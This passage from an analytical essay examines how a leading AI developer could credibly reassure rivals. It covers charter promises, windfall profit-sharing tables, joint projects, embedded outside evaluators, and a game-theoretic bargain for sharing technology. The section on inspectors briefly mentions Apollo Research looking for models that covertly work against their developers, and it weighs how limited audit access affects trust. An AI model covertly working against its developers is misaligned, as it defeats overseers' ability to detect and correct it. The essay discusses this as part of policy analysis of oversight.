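It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026, but *Our principles*, published in April by its chief executive, Sam Altman, does not repeat the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wrote that the company would update its positions as it learned more and would be open about doing so. A rival cannot safely rely on principles that the company expects to revise, even if it is open about the changes.

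A rival probably could not sue OpenAI for continuing to compete, because the charter is a statement of principles and not a contract between them. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more power to hold the company to its promises. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks the company's restructuring, the foundation alone appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety decisions. But critics point out in *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be overruling themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these arrangements and could sue to enforce them. A lawsuit would threaten a company that needs investors and customers, but it would be much less of a threat to one with a decisive advantage over everyone, including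 the government.

### A share of the winnings

A leader could also promise to share what it wins. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The rate would rise in steps, as with income tax, based on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

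| Part of the company's annual profits | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | None |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company that earned $5 trillion in profit when gross world product was $268 trillion would donate $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. A company whose profit equaled half of gross world product would donate 44% of it.

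How much the pledge shows about a company's motives depends on when the company makes it. O'Keefe and his co-authors estimated that for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, the expected cost was about $650 million in present value. A cynical company might pay that for the publicity. If a company had a 20% chance of owing the same yearly sum starting in ten years, the expected cost would be roughly $400 billion at the same 10% discount rate. The pledge would then be much better evidence of good motives, but harder to get past shareholders. The low expected cost of an early pledge is one reason they think American company law would allow it.

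Anthropic's offer is vaguer. The company is willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A fixed formula would leave less room to argue later about what is fair.

Courts would have to enforce the clause after a victory, and they could do so only while the state remained stronger than the company. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that the clause probably could not by itself stop a company from deliberately breaking it. The clause would also do little to reassure Chinese officials, who would still expect to lose power after an American victory.

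### Building it together

A joint project would give followers part of the technology from the start, so they would not have to rely on a promise to share it later. The leading American companies have taken only a small step toward one. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Each still trains its own models. The companies worry that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might forbid closer cooperation, and critics suspect that they want to use safety as an excuse to compete less.

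One argument against merging comes from OpenAI, whose *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A single project would make careless racing less likely, but if its managers turned out to have bad motives, nobody else could resist them.

A joint project could enforce itself as long as no partner could finish or run the system alone, for instance if each held a different part of the model's weights. Once one partner had a complete copy, it could shut the others out, as the United States did to Britain in 1946. The knowledge British scientists had gained on the Manhattan Project gave Britain some protection, but it still took Britain six years to test its own bomb, which would be far too long in a winner-take-all race.

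### Letting outsiders watch the leader

Outside inspectors could check some of a leader's claims directly. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that included outside audits. The White House announced no way to enforce it, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

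OpenAI began its programme on 16 November with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Critics told NPR that this is much less than Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

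The inspectors' narrow access matters because a clean report is reassuring only if they would probably have found a problem. If outsiders are 50% confident in a company and the inspectors had no chance of finding a problem, a clean report should leave that confidence at 50%.

| Chance that inspectors would have exposed a badly motivated company | Outsiders' confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|
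| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 91% |

One of Apollo's terms partly makes up for the limits by making it harder for OpenAI to conceal that it is withholding something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can describe how any removals affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. If OpenAI will not confirm something that employees told the inspectors, Apollo can report the refusal.

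Inspectors can warn others while there is still time to act. But OpenAI does not have to renew the programme after four months, and nobody could force a company that had won the race to keep its inspectors. Their work would bind the winner only if they had checked something the company could not change afterwards, such as the design of an automatic defence that nobody can switch off.

### Paying the follower in technology

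Each device so far depends either on what the leader does after it wins or on what outsiders can find out beforehand. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the follower accepts losing because it gets its reward during the race.

In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Every discovery is useful, and one of them will be the breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows which. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing.

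The leader gains because it is certain to win. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it shares only knowledge it has already used.

The leader keeps sharing because the follower stays close enough to threaten it. Paying the follower money would not keep it close. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead and pays the follower to stay out of the race, but would stop paying at a lead of five, when the follower would no longer bother to race. At a lead of four, the follower knows that the payments are about to end and that it will soon be too late to race, so it starts racing. At a lead of three, the leader expects this and has less reason to pay. The same reasoning applies back to the starting lead of two, so they never reach a deal. A single large payment also fails, because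 the follower can take the money and keep racing.

Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the follower can then expect them to continue for a long time. In some cases, payments work when sharing does not. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away.

### Why the bargain can survive without inspectors

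Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side cannot check on the other. They first let the follower do research in secret. The follower would have to pay for discoveries it could otherwise get free, and it could not use them openly. An accident would expose the secret research and end the bargain. If the breakthrough is probably many years off, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough, cheating is not worthwhile even without inspections.

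They then consider a leader that can hide its discoveries. The follower can no longer insist on one old discovery for each new one, but it can insist on receiving one at regular intervals and end the bargain if a delivery is missed. The bargain can collapse through bad luck, because an honest leader that makes no new discoveries may eventually have nothing left to hand over.

Sharing can therefore reduce the inspection a deal requires, but each test leaves only one side unable to monitor the other, and each works only under some conditions. If the breakthrough seems close, the follower has more reason to cheat and less time to benefit from what the leader shares. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

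### Neither too close nor too far behind

How far ahead the leader is can determine whether both sides want the bargain. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each state has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. These figures are enough to calculate how often the follower would win an open race.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Does the follower want the bargain? | Does the leader? |
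|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

When the lead is one, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the lead is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries.

The bargain can depend on the stakes being high. In this example, the loser of the race loses 4 in every later period. If it loses only 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough. The bargain also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a follower that is far behind gives up without any bargain. If it is too high, the two sides never both want the bargain at the same gap.

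Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build one within a decade. The final text of 1968 included a promise to help them with peaceful nuclear technology. These countries were close enough to a bomb that the offer was worth making, but far enough behind that they were willing to accept it. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so.

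Other explanations fit the same record, such as American promises to defend allies. The historian Dane Swango argues that the treaty was not a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping the countries that signed and did help some that had not signed. The treaty also has inspectors, so it cannot show that sharing works without them.

### Does sharing speed the follower up?

Civilian nuclear assistance has sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of those studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme, so that commitment may offset some of the harm done by the assistance.

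The same danger exists in their model. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead, makes ten more and shares ten old ones before the bargain breaks down. The follower would then have a 24% chance of winning the renewed race. If the leader had shared nothing while the follower stood still, it would be twelve ahead, and the follower's chance would be about 0.6%. The leader's promise to keep sharing is believable only because sharing has kept its rival close enough to threaten it. In the Armstrong model, a close and hostile rival would also push the leader to cut its precautions once the race resumed.

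A leader could reduce the danger by sharing only knowledge that does not help with the breakthrough. The nuclear treaty tried to do this by sharing technology for power stations but not for bombs, though the two overlapped. The overlap is probably greater in AI, where a better training method might improve both a medical model and a superintelligence. Methods for making AI safe might be easier to share, but a follower that could already build its own AI might not give up the race in exchange for them.

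The leader also has less to offer if the follower can get much of the leader's knowledge anyway. Chinese developers already learn from American models by distillation, and they would not give up research in return for what they can copy. Better security would give the leader more to trade, but it would also widen the gap, perhaps until the leader no longer wanted to trade.

The leader could also let the follower use its AI over the internet, which would give the follower many of the benefits while revealing little about how the AI works. But as with a promise of money, the leader could go back on its word. It could switch the service off whenever it liked, and by then the follower might be too far behind to race.
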